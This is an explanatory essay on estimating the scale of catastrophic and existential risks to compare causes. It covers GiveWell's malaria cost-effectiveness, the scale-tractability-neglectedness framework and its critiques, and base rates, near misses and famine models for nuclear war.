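# Estimating the scale of existential and catastrophic risks to compare causes

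## What is being compared, and why trials cannot settle it

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing whole problems, such as malaria or nuclear war, before choosing among the projects that address them. People usually do it to decide where to put money or time. A donor with a million dollars could fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, defences against engineered pandemics, work to lower the chance of nuclear war, or policies that cut greenhouse gas emissions. A graduate could spend a career on any one of these, but hardly on all four. Each risk could kill a very large number of people, and money that goes to one is not available for the others.

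The donor and the graduate both want to know how much good one more dollar, or one more year of work, would do in each field. In some areas of charity, people have estimated this fairly directly. One such estimate appears in full below, because most methods for comparing catastrophes are substitutes for this kind of estimate.

### A direct estimate

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that a $3,000 donation can save a child's life. He takes the figure from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. By contrast, he says government health services in Britain and the US will spend over $1 million to save a life.

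GiveWell (2024) traced $3,000 through a programme in Nigeria that gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the season when malaria spreads most. One course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so the money pays for 2,189 courses. A child needs 4.4 on average for a full season, so this is enough for 498 children. GiveWell would expect malaria to kill 4.1 children a year in the protected population if there were no medicine (this includes some older, untreated children, since treating the under-fives also slows transmission around them). About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, fall in the season when the medicine protects. Studies suggest that it prevents 46% of these, or 1.3 deaths. Finally, GiveWell lowers the estimate to one life saved, because other funders will move part of their own money elsewhere once this donation arrives.

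The 70% is a rough figure, and the last step is a judgement about how other donors behave. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) also notes that an observational study of large-scale programmes found smaller effects than the randomised trials had. The $3,000 figure is low too, since GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life for its four recommended programmes between 2022 and 2024. Still, these look like errors of a factor of two or so, not of a thousand, and GiveWell has some chance of catching them because it now checks how past grants turned out after two or three years.

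### Why nobody can do this for a catastrophe

Only the first step of the same calculation works for an AI safety research grant. At an illustrative salary of $150,000, the $3,000 buys about a week of a researcher's time. GiveWell could get its 4.1 expected deaths from Nigerian mortality rates, but there are no mortality rates for an AI takeover, because none has happened. The 46% has no counterpart either, because no trial has compared the survival of civilisations with and without an extra week of safety research.

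Even if we had other planets to experiment on, the trial would be hard to run. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year and a programme cuts that to 0.9%, which would be a large success. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 150,000 years without the programme and another 150,000 with it. In practice they can observe only one history, and they could not continue after an extinction.

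There is more evidence about some of the four risks than others. The historical record includes many wars and pandemics, and scientists can measure warming as it happens. But the record lacks the extreme versions of these events, which are the ones that matter here.

Success is also hard to see. If a new laboratory rule prevents an outbreak in 2031, observers see only a year without an outbreak, which was the most likely outcome even without the rule. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a malaria programme saved any particular child either, since most untreated children survive too, but they can compare thousands of treated and untreated children and find fewer deaths among the treated.

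Much of the money also pays for research or advocacy, whose effects depend on other people's decisions. Such effects can sometimes be measured. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American funder, describes its work on lead poisoning, where a grant may aim to change policy but the funder can still measure lead in spices and then in blood. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%. A funder of AI or biosecurity work can count early results, such as papers published or rules adopted, but has to judge how much they change the probability of disaster.

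When the goal is something like making a bioterrorist catastrophe less likely, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. For global health, by contrast, it can set a numerical standard. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a health grant has to buy a year of healthy life for $100. Todd ranks AI among the most pressing problems but concedes that progress on it is much harder to recognise than progress on global health, or even on pandemics.

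A donor could reasonably stay with malaria, where the feedback is better, but that choice also rests on a guess. Someone who gives nothing to prevent catastrophes because the figures are missing is acting as if those figures were small, and the lack of a trial is not evidence that they are.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Anyone estimating these risks first has to define the outcome they want to prevent. A *global catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years, which means over 800 million deaths in a world of about 8 billion people. By Todd's figure, COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, so it would have had to be about forty times as deadly to qualify. Funders often use looser definitions. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* counts anything that could do severe or even irreversible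 harm to people on a global scale, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

*Extinction* means that no humans survive. Extinction risk is the probability that this happens by a stated date. The date matters because a 1% risk by 2030 is far more alarming than a 1% risk by 2100.

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Lasting disempowerment would count, such as AI systems permanently taking control of the world while people survived under their power. The term is the least settled of the three, and Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that its meaning is not completely clear. One open question is whether to judge an event by how history turns out afterwards or by how much it damages humanity's prospects at the time.

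Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The first leaves about 80 million survivors. It is a global catastrophe on any definition but not extinction, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only people alive today, but vastly worse for someone who also counts the generations that would have followed.

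Most people do not share that second view when first asked. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Among the 213 who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, only 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was a bigger loss than going from no deaths to 80% dead. The share was 50% in a separate group who read a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future, and 77% in a group who read that this future would be far better than the present. A survey cannot show which answer is right, but these results suggest that a donor who takes extinction as the outcome is making a value judgement that many others would not make, or would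 make only after some prompting.

The judgement affects how causes are ranked. Todd places climate change below AI and pandemics partly because he finds nothing in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that warming would destroy civilisation. Someone who counted deaths and hardship this century might rank them differently.

### Expected value, and two easy mistakes

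Estimators compare outcomes that may never happen by calculating *expected value*, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths has an expected toll of 80 million deaths.

Two hypothetical risks show how this interacts with the choice of outcome. One is a 10% chance of a recoverable disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, and the other is a 1% chance of extinction. The expected death toll is 160 million for the recoverable disaster and 80 million for extinction. A donor who counts deaths should therefore worry twice as much about the recoverable disaster, while a donor who counts only extinction would give it no weight.

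Expected value also differs from the way many people set priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a set of surveys with American and Chinese participants, asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was around 30%. An expected-value calculation has no such threshold. It may favor spending the next dollar on a 1% risk over a 30% risk if that dollar would reduce the 1% risk by more.

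People often confuse *absolute* and *relative* reductions in risk. The 46% in the malaria calculation is a relative reduction, which cuts 2.9 deaths by 1.3. Todd estimates that a 1% cut in the probability of a disaster that would kill everyone does as much good as saving about 80 million people. That holds if 1% means one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%. If it means 1% of the existing risk, a 5% risk falls only to 4.95%, and the expected saving is 4 million lives, a twentieth as much. To avoid this confusion, people who work on these estimates often use the *basis point*, which is one hundredth of a percentage point of absolute risk. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive now.

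That gives a rough sense of what a catastrophe grant has to achieve. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to its chosen programmes in 2025 and estimates that they will save 86,000 lives. By the same count, spending that sum on preventing extinction would do equally well if it lowered the risk by about a tenth of a basis point, or one chance in 93,000. No trial can show whether $427 million can buy that much.

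The other mistake is to treat *average* impact as *marginal* impact, which is the difference that one more unit of resources makes, given what others already do. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of an imaginary charity that can spend $1 million on mosquito nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million more where it is milder, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is funded saves one life per $8,000. Similarly, arms control since 1945 may have been worth many times its cost, but that would be weak evidence of what the next arms-control grant will do.

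### Where the practice came from

GiveWell, founded in 2007, did much to establish the practice of comparing very different charities by what a dollar buys. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy wanted to consider problems for which nobody could do a calculation like the Nigerian one, so it compared them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness.

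80,000 Hours turned these criteria into a quantitative method with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed. The institute's researchers also introduced Todd and his colleagues to the argument that future generations make extinction especially bad, which greatly changed their advice. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how their focus moved from global poverty in 2009 to factory farming, then engineered pandemics, and then AI.

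GiveWell helped create Open Philanthropy, which has paid part of GiveWell's operating costs, and 80,000 Hours developed its method with help from Oxford. Because these groups developed together, any agreement among them on a ranking is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

Estimators usually work in roughly the same order. They fix an outcome, then split the value of an extra dollar into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Next they estimate the probability of each catastrophe, using historical records and models where they exist and experts and forecasters where they do not. They convert that probability into an amount of harm, which depends partly on the weight they give to future generations. Then they count the money and labour already devoted to the problem and judge how much more progress an increase would bring. The result is usually a very small number,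 too small for intuition to be much help, so it needs checking before anyone compares the four risks and decides where the money or the career should go.

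## Breaking marginal impact into scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can directly measure how much an extra $1 million changes the risk of nuclear war, so estimators usually estimate three other quantities that may be easier to judge. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how large a percentage increase the extra $1 million is.

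Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, developed a verbal version of this three-factor framework around 2013. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact units in late 2014. 80,000 Hours still compares problems mainly on these three factors.

### The identity

Marginal impact is scale × tractability × neglectedness, in these units:

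| Factor | Units |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the share solved and the proportional increase, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

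Suppose a problem will kill a million people, the world spends $100 million on it, and 1% more spending would solve 0.05% of it. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would save 500 lives, at a cost of $2,000 per life.

Some calculus shows what tractability has to contain. Let U(R) be the benefit when R dollars go to a problem, and U_total the benefit of solving it completely. The value of the next dollar is the slope, U′(R). Scale is U_total. One more dollar on top of R is a proportional increase of 1/R, so 1/R is neglectedness. As a reader worked out in the discussion under Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), tractability then has to be

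U′(R) · R / U_total

and the product of the three factors is

U_total × [U′(R) · R / U_total] × 1/R = U′(R).

The identity therefore holds for every problem that already receives some spending (at R = 0, 1/R is undefined). But for the same reason, it contains no information about any particular problem. U_total and R cancel, so an estimator who already knew U′(R) would need neither.

In practice, people usually ask what doubling the resources would do, which is not quite the same as asking what the next dollar would do. If returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling brings the same benefit, the first dollar of a doubling does about 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar in it. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would matter a great deal for a project that achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

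### How 80,000 Hours scores a problem

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* (mostly written in 2017, with some updates from 2019) turns the identity into a scoring system. The quantities vary so widely that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten and one point a factor of about three. Adding scores is then the same as multiplying the quantities, because log(AB) = log A + log B.

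For example, 80,000 Hours estimates spending on global health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. The ratio is at least 3,000, which gives factory farming a lead of about seven points on neglectedness. Todd gives a newer figure of about $400 million for philanthropic work on factory farming, which would narrow the lead to just under six points.

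Tractability was at first a qualitative rating. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours (2017) redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources should solve, and suggested 10% to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

The full set of scores, with scale measured in extinction risk, looks like this:

| Score | Scale: fall in extinction risk if solved (percentage points) | Neglectedness: full-time staff, or dollars a year | Tractability: share solved by doubling effort |
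|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | | |
| 14 | 1 | | |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1, or $100,000 | |
| 10 | 0.01 (one basis point) | 10, or $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001 | 100, or $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 1,000, or $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 10,000, or $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 100,000, or $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001 | 1 million, or $100 billion | 0.01% |

Scale can move the result by a factor of 100 million, neglectedness by a million and tractability by only 10,000.

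For a catastrophe, solving a share of the problem means removing that share of its probability. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a problem completely the same score as a certain 10% reduction in the problem. This helps in scoring problems such as the control of advanced AI, where half a solution may be worth little but more work can still raise the chance of a complete one.

80,000 Hours also scores scale by other measures, including economic output and years of healthy life. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point scores 14 points, as does saving a billion years of healthy life every year. These exchange rates are judgement calls that 80,000 Hours does not fully explain, and it concedes that its measures are somewhat out of date. Comparisons between two problems on the same measure do not depend on the exchange rates.

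Suppose that solving a problem would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points (a scale score of 16), that 1,000 people work on it (a neglectedness score of 6), and that doubling their number would solve a tenth of it (a tractability score of 6). The scores add up to 28, which 80,000 Hours converts into a 0.001% reduction in existential risk per extra person. Calculating the effect directly gives the same answer. Solving a tenth of the problem cuts the risk by one percentage point, and this takes 1,000 extra people, so each contributes a thousandth of a percentage point.

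That is an enormous effect for one person to have. Counting only people alive now, it amounts to saving 80,000 lives in expectation, nearly as many as GiveWell expects to save with all the money it directed in 2025. Such a problem may exist, or one of the three inputs may be far too high. Adding the inputs doesn't show which is true, and 80,000 Hours recommends using the totals only to compare problems.

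The conversion also leaves the period vague. If doubling the workforce means keeping 2,000 people instead of 1,000 in the field for 30 years, then the tenth of a basis point is the result of a whole career, and a single year of work would contribute about a thirtieth of it.

The scores are easy to misread. When money and staff give different scores for neglectedness, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. But its own example gives a 4 to a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, which should score 2 according to its table. Anyone who copied the example would overrate the problem tenfold.

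### One problem, one definition

U_total and R cancel only if they refer to the same problem in all three factors. Many mistakes come from defining the problem differently from one factor to the next.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people work on preventing pandemics and 1,000 of them work on engineered ones. If an estimator bases scale on the expected deaths in all pandemics but neglectedness on only the 1,000 specialists, the total will be two points too high. This is a tenfold overestimate, even if both numbers are accurate.

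By contrast, redefining the problem does no harm if the estimator uses the new definition throughout. Another reader of Kwa gave the example of hunger. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, so one could call the problem of feeding everyone more than 90% solved. If doubling the current effort would feed another 1% of humanity, that would solve 1% of the problem of feeding everyone, or about 10% of the problem of feeding those who are still hungry. The narrower definition makes tractability about ten times higher and scale about ten times lower, so their product does not change. A tractability score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the estimator counted as solving the problem.

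Comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can also mislead. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours accepts that result, but notes that people could deliberately make a problem look better or worse by changing how broadly they define it. If an estimator splits a problem into two equally promising halves, each has half the scale and half the resources, so marginal impact stays the same. A narrower problem looks better only when it is a more promising part of the broader one. A fair comparison of AI with pandemics would therefore use either the most promising part of each or the whole of each.

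*ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations, describes a related mistake. People sometimes score an approach, such as vaccines, as if it were a problem, such as disease. But an approach may solve only a small part of a problem, even with unlimited money. If better vaccines could remove at most a fifth of the risk from pandemics, their scale is a fifth that of pandemics, which lowers the score by about 1.4 points. An estimator who keeps the full scale, and then asks how much faster vaccine research would go with twice the money, counts risk that vaccines can't remove.

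### Counting one fact twice

According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has argued that the boundaries between scale, tractability and neglectedness are vague, and that people end up counting the same consideration under two of them.

When few people work on a problem, an estimator can easily count the same advantage twice. The estimator gives the problem a high score for neglectedness, then raises its tractability score too, on the assumption that a field of ten people must have plenty of easy work left. But if returns are logarithmic, doubling a field solves the same share of the problem whether it starts with ten people or ten thousand, so the neglectedness score already accounts for the easy work. Adding two points for tractability would then make the problem look ten times better than it is. A higher tractability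 score needs evidence other than the small number of people working on the problem, such as a cheap method that has worked elsewhere.

Counting the same indirect research under neglectedness and then lowering tractability because of it marks a cause down twice. For example, little money goes directly into research on the causes of ageing, but much of biomedical research contributes to it without aiming to. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort, then lowers tractability because other researchers have already tried many of the promising ideas. Counting the biomedical research as part of the effort would be just as consistent, provided that "doubling" the effort then means doubling that research as well.

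### Ratings that are not quantities

Many people use the framework without these units. They rate how big, solvable and neglected a problem is as "high" or "low", or give each a mark out of five. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, lists reasons to do this when a calculation is impractical, including that a major error in one part of the research does less damage and that the estimator has to look at the problem from several angles.

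Informal ratings are enough to rank two problems when one scores higher on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Todd, for example, thinks engineered pandemics are larger in scale than climate change because they could kill over 90% of people, and that they get far less money and are unusually solvable. Anyone who accepts all three judgements can rank pandemics higher without multiplying the factors. But when each problem scores higher on at least one factor, informal ratings cannot rank them, as Effective Altruism Concepts notes. AI and pandemics may be such a pair, if AI is the larger risk and pandemics are easier to reduce.

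Multiplying marks out of five for scale, tractability and neglectedness can rank causes wrongly, because it assumes that a 5 is five times as much as a 1 on every factor. Suppose cause A gets 5 for scale, 2 for tractability and 2 for neglectedness, while cause B gets 3 for each. The products are 20 and 27, so B ranks higher. But if each extra mark means a factor of 100 for scale, 2 for tractability and 10 for neglectedness, then A is 10,000 times larger, half as tractable and a tenth as neglected, which makes it 500 times better than B.

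### Are the three factors worth the trouble?

In 2019 John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued against the framework on the grounds that its units cancel. To score tractability, an estimator has to know what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. If the field spends $100 million a year, that means knowing what another $100 million would achieve. The estimator then already has the cost-effectiveness figure that the framework is supposed to stand in for, so bringing in current spending and cancelling it again adds nothing.

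Halstead would estimate the effect of money directly wherever possible. One of his examples is a calculation by Jason Matheny, in which a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids saves lives at $2.50 each. The calculation doesn't require knowing how much the world already spends on asteroids. Where a direct estimate isn't possible, Halstead suggested a cruder method, in which the estimator compares problems by the ratio of scale to current resources and then judges whether anything else, such as political opposition, is important enough to reverse the order. This method gives a rough ranking but no totals.

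Defenders of the framework reply that people are better at judging the three factors separately than at judging marginal impact directly. Hardly anyone has a useful opinion about what $1,000 would do for the control of advanced AI. More people could say something sensible about how bad losing control would be, or whether doubling the number of researchers would make a noticeable difference, and current spending can be counted. Halstead answered that both approaches require some idea of what it would cost to solve the problem.

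Splitting the estimate makes errors easier to find, although Halstead is right that it creates no new information. Suppose two people's estimates for AI safety research differ by a factor of 1,000. From the final figures alone, they can't tell why. If both split their estimates, they may find that they agree about current spending, differ by a factor of three about scale, and disagree about tractability by enough to explain the rest of the gap, so they can focus their discussion there.

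The identity can also be used in reverse to check direct estimates. Suppose someone estimates that $25,000 of research removes one basis point of extinction risk, in a field that spends $100 million a year on a risk of 10 percentage points. At that price, doubling the field's budget would remove 4,000 basis points, which is four times the entire risk. The estimate therefore implies an absurdly high tractability, which is hard to notice from the $25,000 figure alone.

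The disagreement is also fairly narrow, because 80,000 Hours accepts comparing the cost-effectiveness of past interventions where the data exist and the outcomes match. It built the framework for political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions, not to replace direct estimates such as GiveWell's malaria calculation. It considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score. An asteroid survey has a price and a fairly clear effect, so its cost-effectiveness can also be estimated without the three scores. Scoring the factors separately seems more useful for AI safety research, where a direct estimate would be mostly guesswork.

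Michael Dickens made a different objection in 2016. People choose between interventions, such as a lobbying campaign or a medical treatment, and not between causes. The scores describe problems, and someone with a particular grant to assess should estimate what that grant would do. A whole field's score can also hide what is inside it. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, makes this point about neglectedness. To put invented numbers on it, imagine that $10 billion a year goes to a problem but only $1 million to one promising method. The problem scores 2 for neglectedness and the method scores 10, a difference of 10,000 times. An estimator who stopped at the 2 might never look further. (Scoring the method fairly would also mean counting only the part of the problem that this method could solve.)

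Nobody can compare interventions before finding them, and there are far too many to investigate them all. Dickens himself thought the three factors useful for a rough overview of a cause before looking at its interventions. A graduate choosing a field also cannot compare the projects of the next 40 years, because most of them do not exist yet. And 80,000 Hours does consider interventions when it scores tractability, since it looks for the best ones in the field and considers how much each might achieve and how likely it is to work. A donor with a specific proposal has less use for the scores and should assess it directly, as Dickens recommends.

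### When returns do not diminish

The framework counts a small R in a problem's favour. This makes intuitive sense only if extra effort achieves less as the total grows. Kwa's exception is a backyard full of trash, where paying people to haul it away costs roughly the same for every load.

Suppose the pile is 1,000 bags and each bag costs $10 to remove. After $1,000 of spending, 100 bags are gone, and doubling the spending would clear another 10% of the original pile. After $4,000, 400 bags are gone, and doubling the spending would clear another 40%. Tractability has risen fourfold and neglectedness has fallen fourfold, so the identity still gives the right answer, that the next $10 removes one bag. But someone who scored tractability once and then lowered only neglectedness as spending grew would conclude that the job had become four times less worthwhile.

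The usual definition of tractability suits logarithmic returns best. If progress is X = a log W, where W is the work done so far, then tractability is the constant a, which reflects how hard the problem is overall. With linear returns, X = W, tractability is W, which does not reflect how hard the problem is. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, find it counterintuitive that such a problem should become more tractable as people do more work on it.

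Their alternative begins with the total work W₀ that a full solution X₀ would take. Progress per unit of extra work, dX/dW, then splits into

dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × [(dX/dW) / (X₀/W₀)].

The new definition of tractability is X₀/W₀, the average progress per unit of work over the whole job. The term in square brackets replaces neglectedness, and MacAskill and colleagues call it *leverage*. It is the progress from the next unit of work divided by the progress from the average unit. If a problem needs 10,000 years of labour in total, the average year solves 0.01% of it. If the next year would solve 0.05%, leverage is 5.

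In the trash pile example, leverage is 1 throughout. Leverage falls when returns diminish because people do the easy work first. It would rise for a while if early work mostly prepared for later work, as it might in a campaign for a treaty. Leverage can be high even when many people are working on the problem, so it differs from neglectedness in the usual sense.

The drawback is having to estimate W₀. A contractor can do this for a pile of trash, but nobody knows how many years of labour it would take to remove the risk of nuclear war or of an AI takeover, or whether any amount would be enough. W₀ cancels out of the product, so a wrong estimate doesn't change the result if the estimator uses the same value in both places. But the estimator then needs another way to find dX/dW, so Halstead's objection still applies.

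Leverage is easier to use as a question than as a number: before giving a problem credit for being neglected, an estimator can ask whether the next person to join would find easier work than the average person already working on it. For research on controlling AI, the answer may well be yes, if the first researchers take up the most promising ideas. It is closer to no for stockpiling masks for essential workers before a pandemic, since each mask costs about the same and protects about as well as the one before until every worker has enough.

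## Estimating probabilities from records, near misses and models

Estimating the scale of a risk requires knowing how likely the catastrophe is. GiveWell could look up how many Nigerian children die of malaria, but the four risks have no equivalent mortality table, and each needs a different substitute. Estimators can use a short history with some near misses for nuclear war, a long history for pandemics, and physical models for climate change. An AI takeover has no history and no agreed model, so people usually break it into steps and guess the probability of each.

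### Base rates for nuclear war

Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in the past. According to an analysis published by CNN (2022), the base rate of nuclear war is zero because nobody has fought one, but the risk is obviously not zero. The base rate also depends on what counts as a nuclear war. Two nuclear-armed countries have never used nuclear weapons on each other, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, so countries have used them in one war in about 80 years.

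Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to get from a count to a probability. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, its probability next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

For 80 years, this gives an annual probability of 1.2% if the count is zero and 2.4% if it is one. The rule assumes that, before the first year, every annual probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, which is an odd assumption for nuclear war. Someone who starts with more faith in deterrence will get a lower figure.

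Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines the historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a yearly probability of about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the US and Russia. The 1.1% is close to Laplace's figure, but it is partly based on the historical evidence, so the match is not an independent check.

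There are many more conventional wars to count. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) treats the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as random events with a constant rate, and gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Most of that record predates nuclear weapons, which may have made big wars rarer. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, after ten between 1914 and 1939, but stretches this calm are not unusual in simulations where the risk stays constant. The risk may have fallen, but 64 years is too short a period to show it.

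### What near misses add

The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin of unknown bias, where heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails. That would suggest a coin heavily weighted towards tails if each toss had landed flat at once, but if some teetered on the edge first, as in a near miss, heads is more likely than the count alone implies.

President Kennedy later put the odds that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about one in 100. Averaged over 80 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year from this crisis alone, and Bundy's imply only about 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 30, even though the two men attended the same meetings.

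False alarms are more common. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. It also describes one from 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up its own echo from the Moon and the North American early-warning system reported with 99.9% certainty that the US was under attack.

The number of alarms is of little use for estimating the risk of war without an estimate of how likely each alarm was to start one. If each of the 1,152 alarms had a 1% chance of starting a war, one would expect more than eleven wars in eight years. For the alarms to add up to a 1% annual risk, the average alarm must have had about a 1 in 14,400 chance. Presumably most were trivial and a handful accounted for nearly all the risk.

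Modellers therefore multiply the number of false alarms a year by the chance that staff fail to recognise one as false and the chance that leaders then launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler did this in 2013 for an accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The range is wide largely because good data exist only for the alarms.

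Near misses are also hard to interpret as evidence. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that a global nuclear war might already have happened if not for two Soviet officers. Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. The world may have been lucky that these two were on duty, or most officers might have done the same, in which case human safeguards work better than the stories suggest.

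### From one year to a century

Annual and century-long risks are easy to confuse, and the conversion is not a matter of multiplying by 100. If the probability is p in every year, the probability of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

A probability P over T years is equivalent to a constant annual probability p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The 43% chance over a century of another war on the scale of the Second World War is therefore 0.56% a year. In the other direction, Rethink Priorities' estimates of 1.1% and 0.38% a year become 67% and 32% over a century.

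An article in Vice converted a 1% annual risk into 10% over a decade and 50% over five decades, which are the figures addition gives. Compounding the annual risk gives 9.6% and 39.5%. The error from addition is small over short periods, but over a century addition would turn a 1% annual risk into a certainty.

A subtler mistake is to compound an average annual risk. Suppose an estimator thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average is 1.05%, which compounds to 65% over a century. But the two rates compound to 9.5% and 87%, which average 48%. The 65% is too high because it holds the annual risk at 1.05% throughout, whereas each decade without a catastrophe would be evidence for the lower rate. Rethink Priorities' 67% probably has the same fault, since nobody knows the true annual rate.

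The formula also shows how little a quiet century proves. An event with an annual probability of 3% has a 5% chance of not happening in 100 years. By the usual standard of statistical significance, then, a century without the event rules out only annual risks above about 3%. It is compatible with a risk of one in a million, and also with one that makes the event 95% likely in the next century. (A handy approximation is that n years without an event cap the annual risk at 3/n.)

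Longer records give tighter caps. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which caps the risk of extinction from natural causes at roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. Some philosophers would loosen that cap, because nobody could observe a history in which humans had died out. The cap also applies only to dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. The risks from AI and engineered pathogens are probably changing from year to year, so a constant p is a poor model for them.

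### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The 0.38% is only the probability of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia. To estimate the death toll, modellers have to work out how many warheads explode, what burns, how much soot rises into the stratosphere, how far the planet cools, how crops respond, and who gets the remaining food. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned, works through these steps and finds that uncertainty grows at each one. The committee did not assign outcomes to its scenarios.

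In one set of linked climate, crop and fishery models, 4,400 warheads explode in a war involving the US, Russia and their allies. The blasts kill 360 million people, and the fires send up 150 million tonnes of soot. Crop calories fall by about 90% within three or four years. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study have no food.

Direct deaths from the largest plausible nuclear war come to about 5% of humanity, below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Including the famine raises the toll to about 85%. Whether even a war of this size counts as a global catastrophe therefore depends on how severe a famine its soot causes.

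Scientists disagree about how high the smoke from a nuclear war would rise. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split that depends largely on where the scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike credible. That is a reason to read their papers carefully, but it doesn't settle the question. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

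The number of warheads that would be used in a war is also uncertain. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000, less than half the 4,400 in the famine models. Its committee considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

The number of people left without food also depends on what survivors do. In the same models, a war between India and Pakistan with 500 warheads leaves 2.5 billion people without food if international trade stops and farmers still feed animals half the usual grain. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone. Nobody expects perfect sharing after a nuclear war, but the difference between the two cases comes entirely from human behaviour, which climate models cannot predict.

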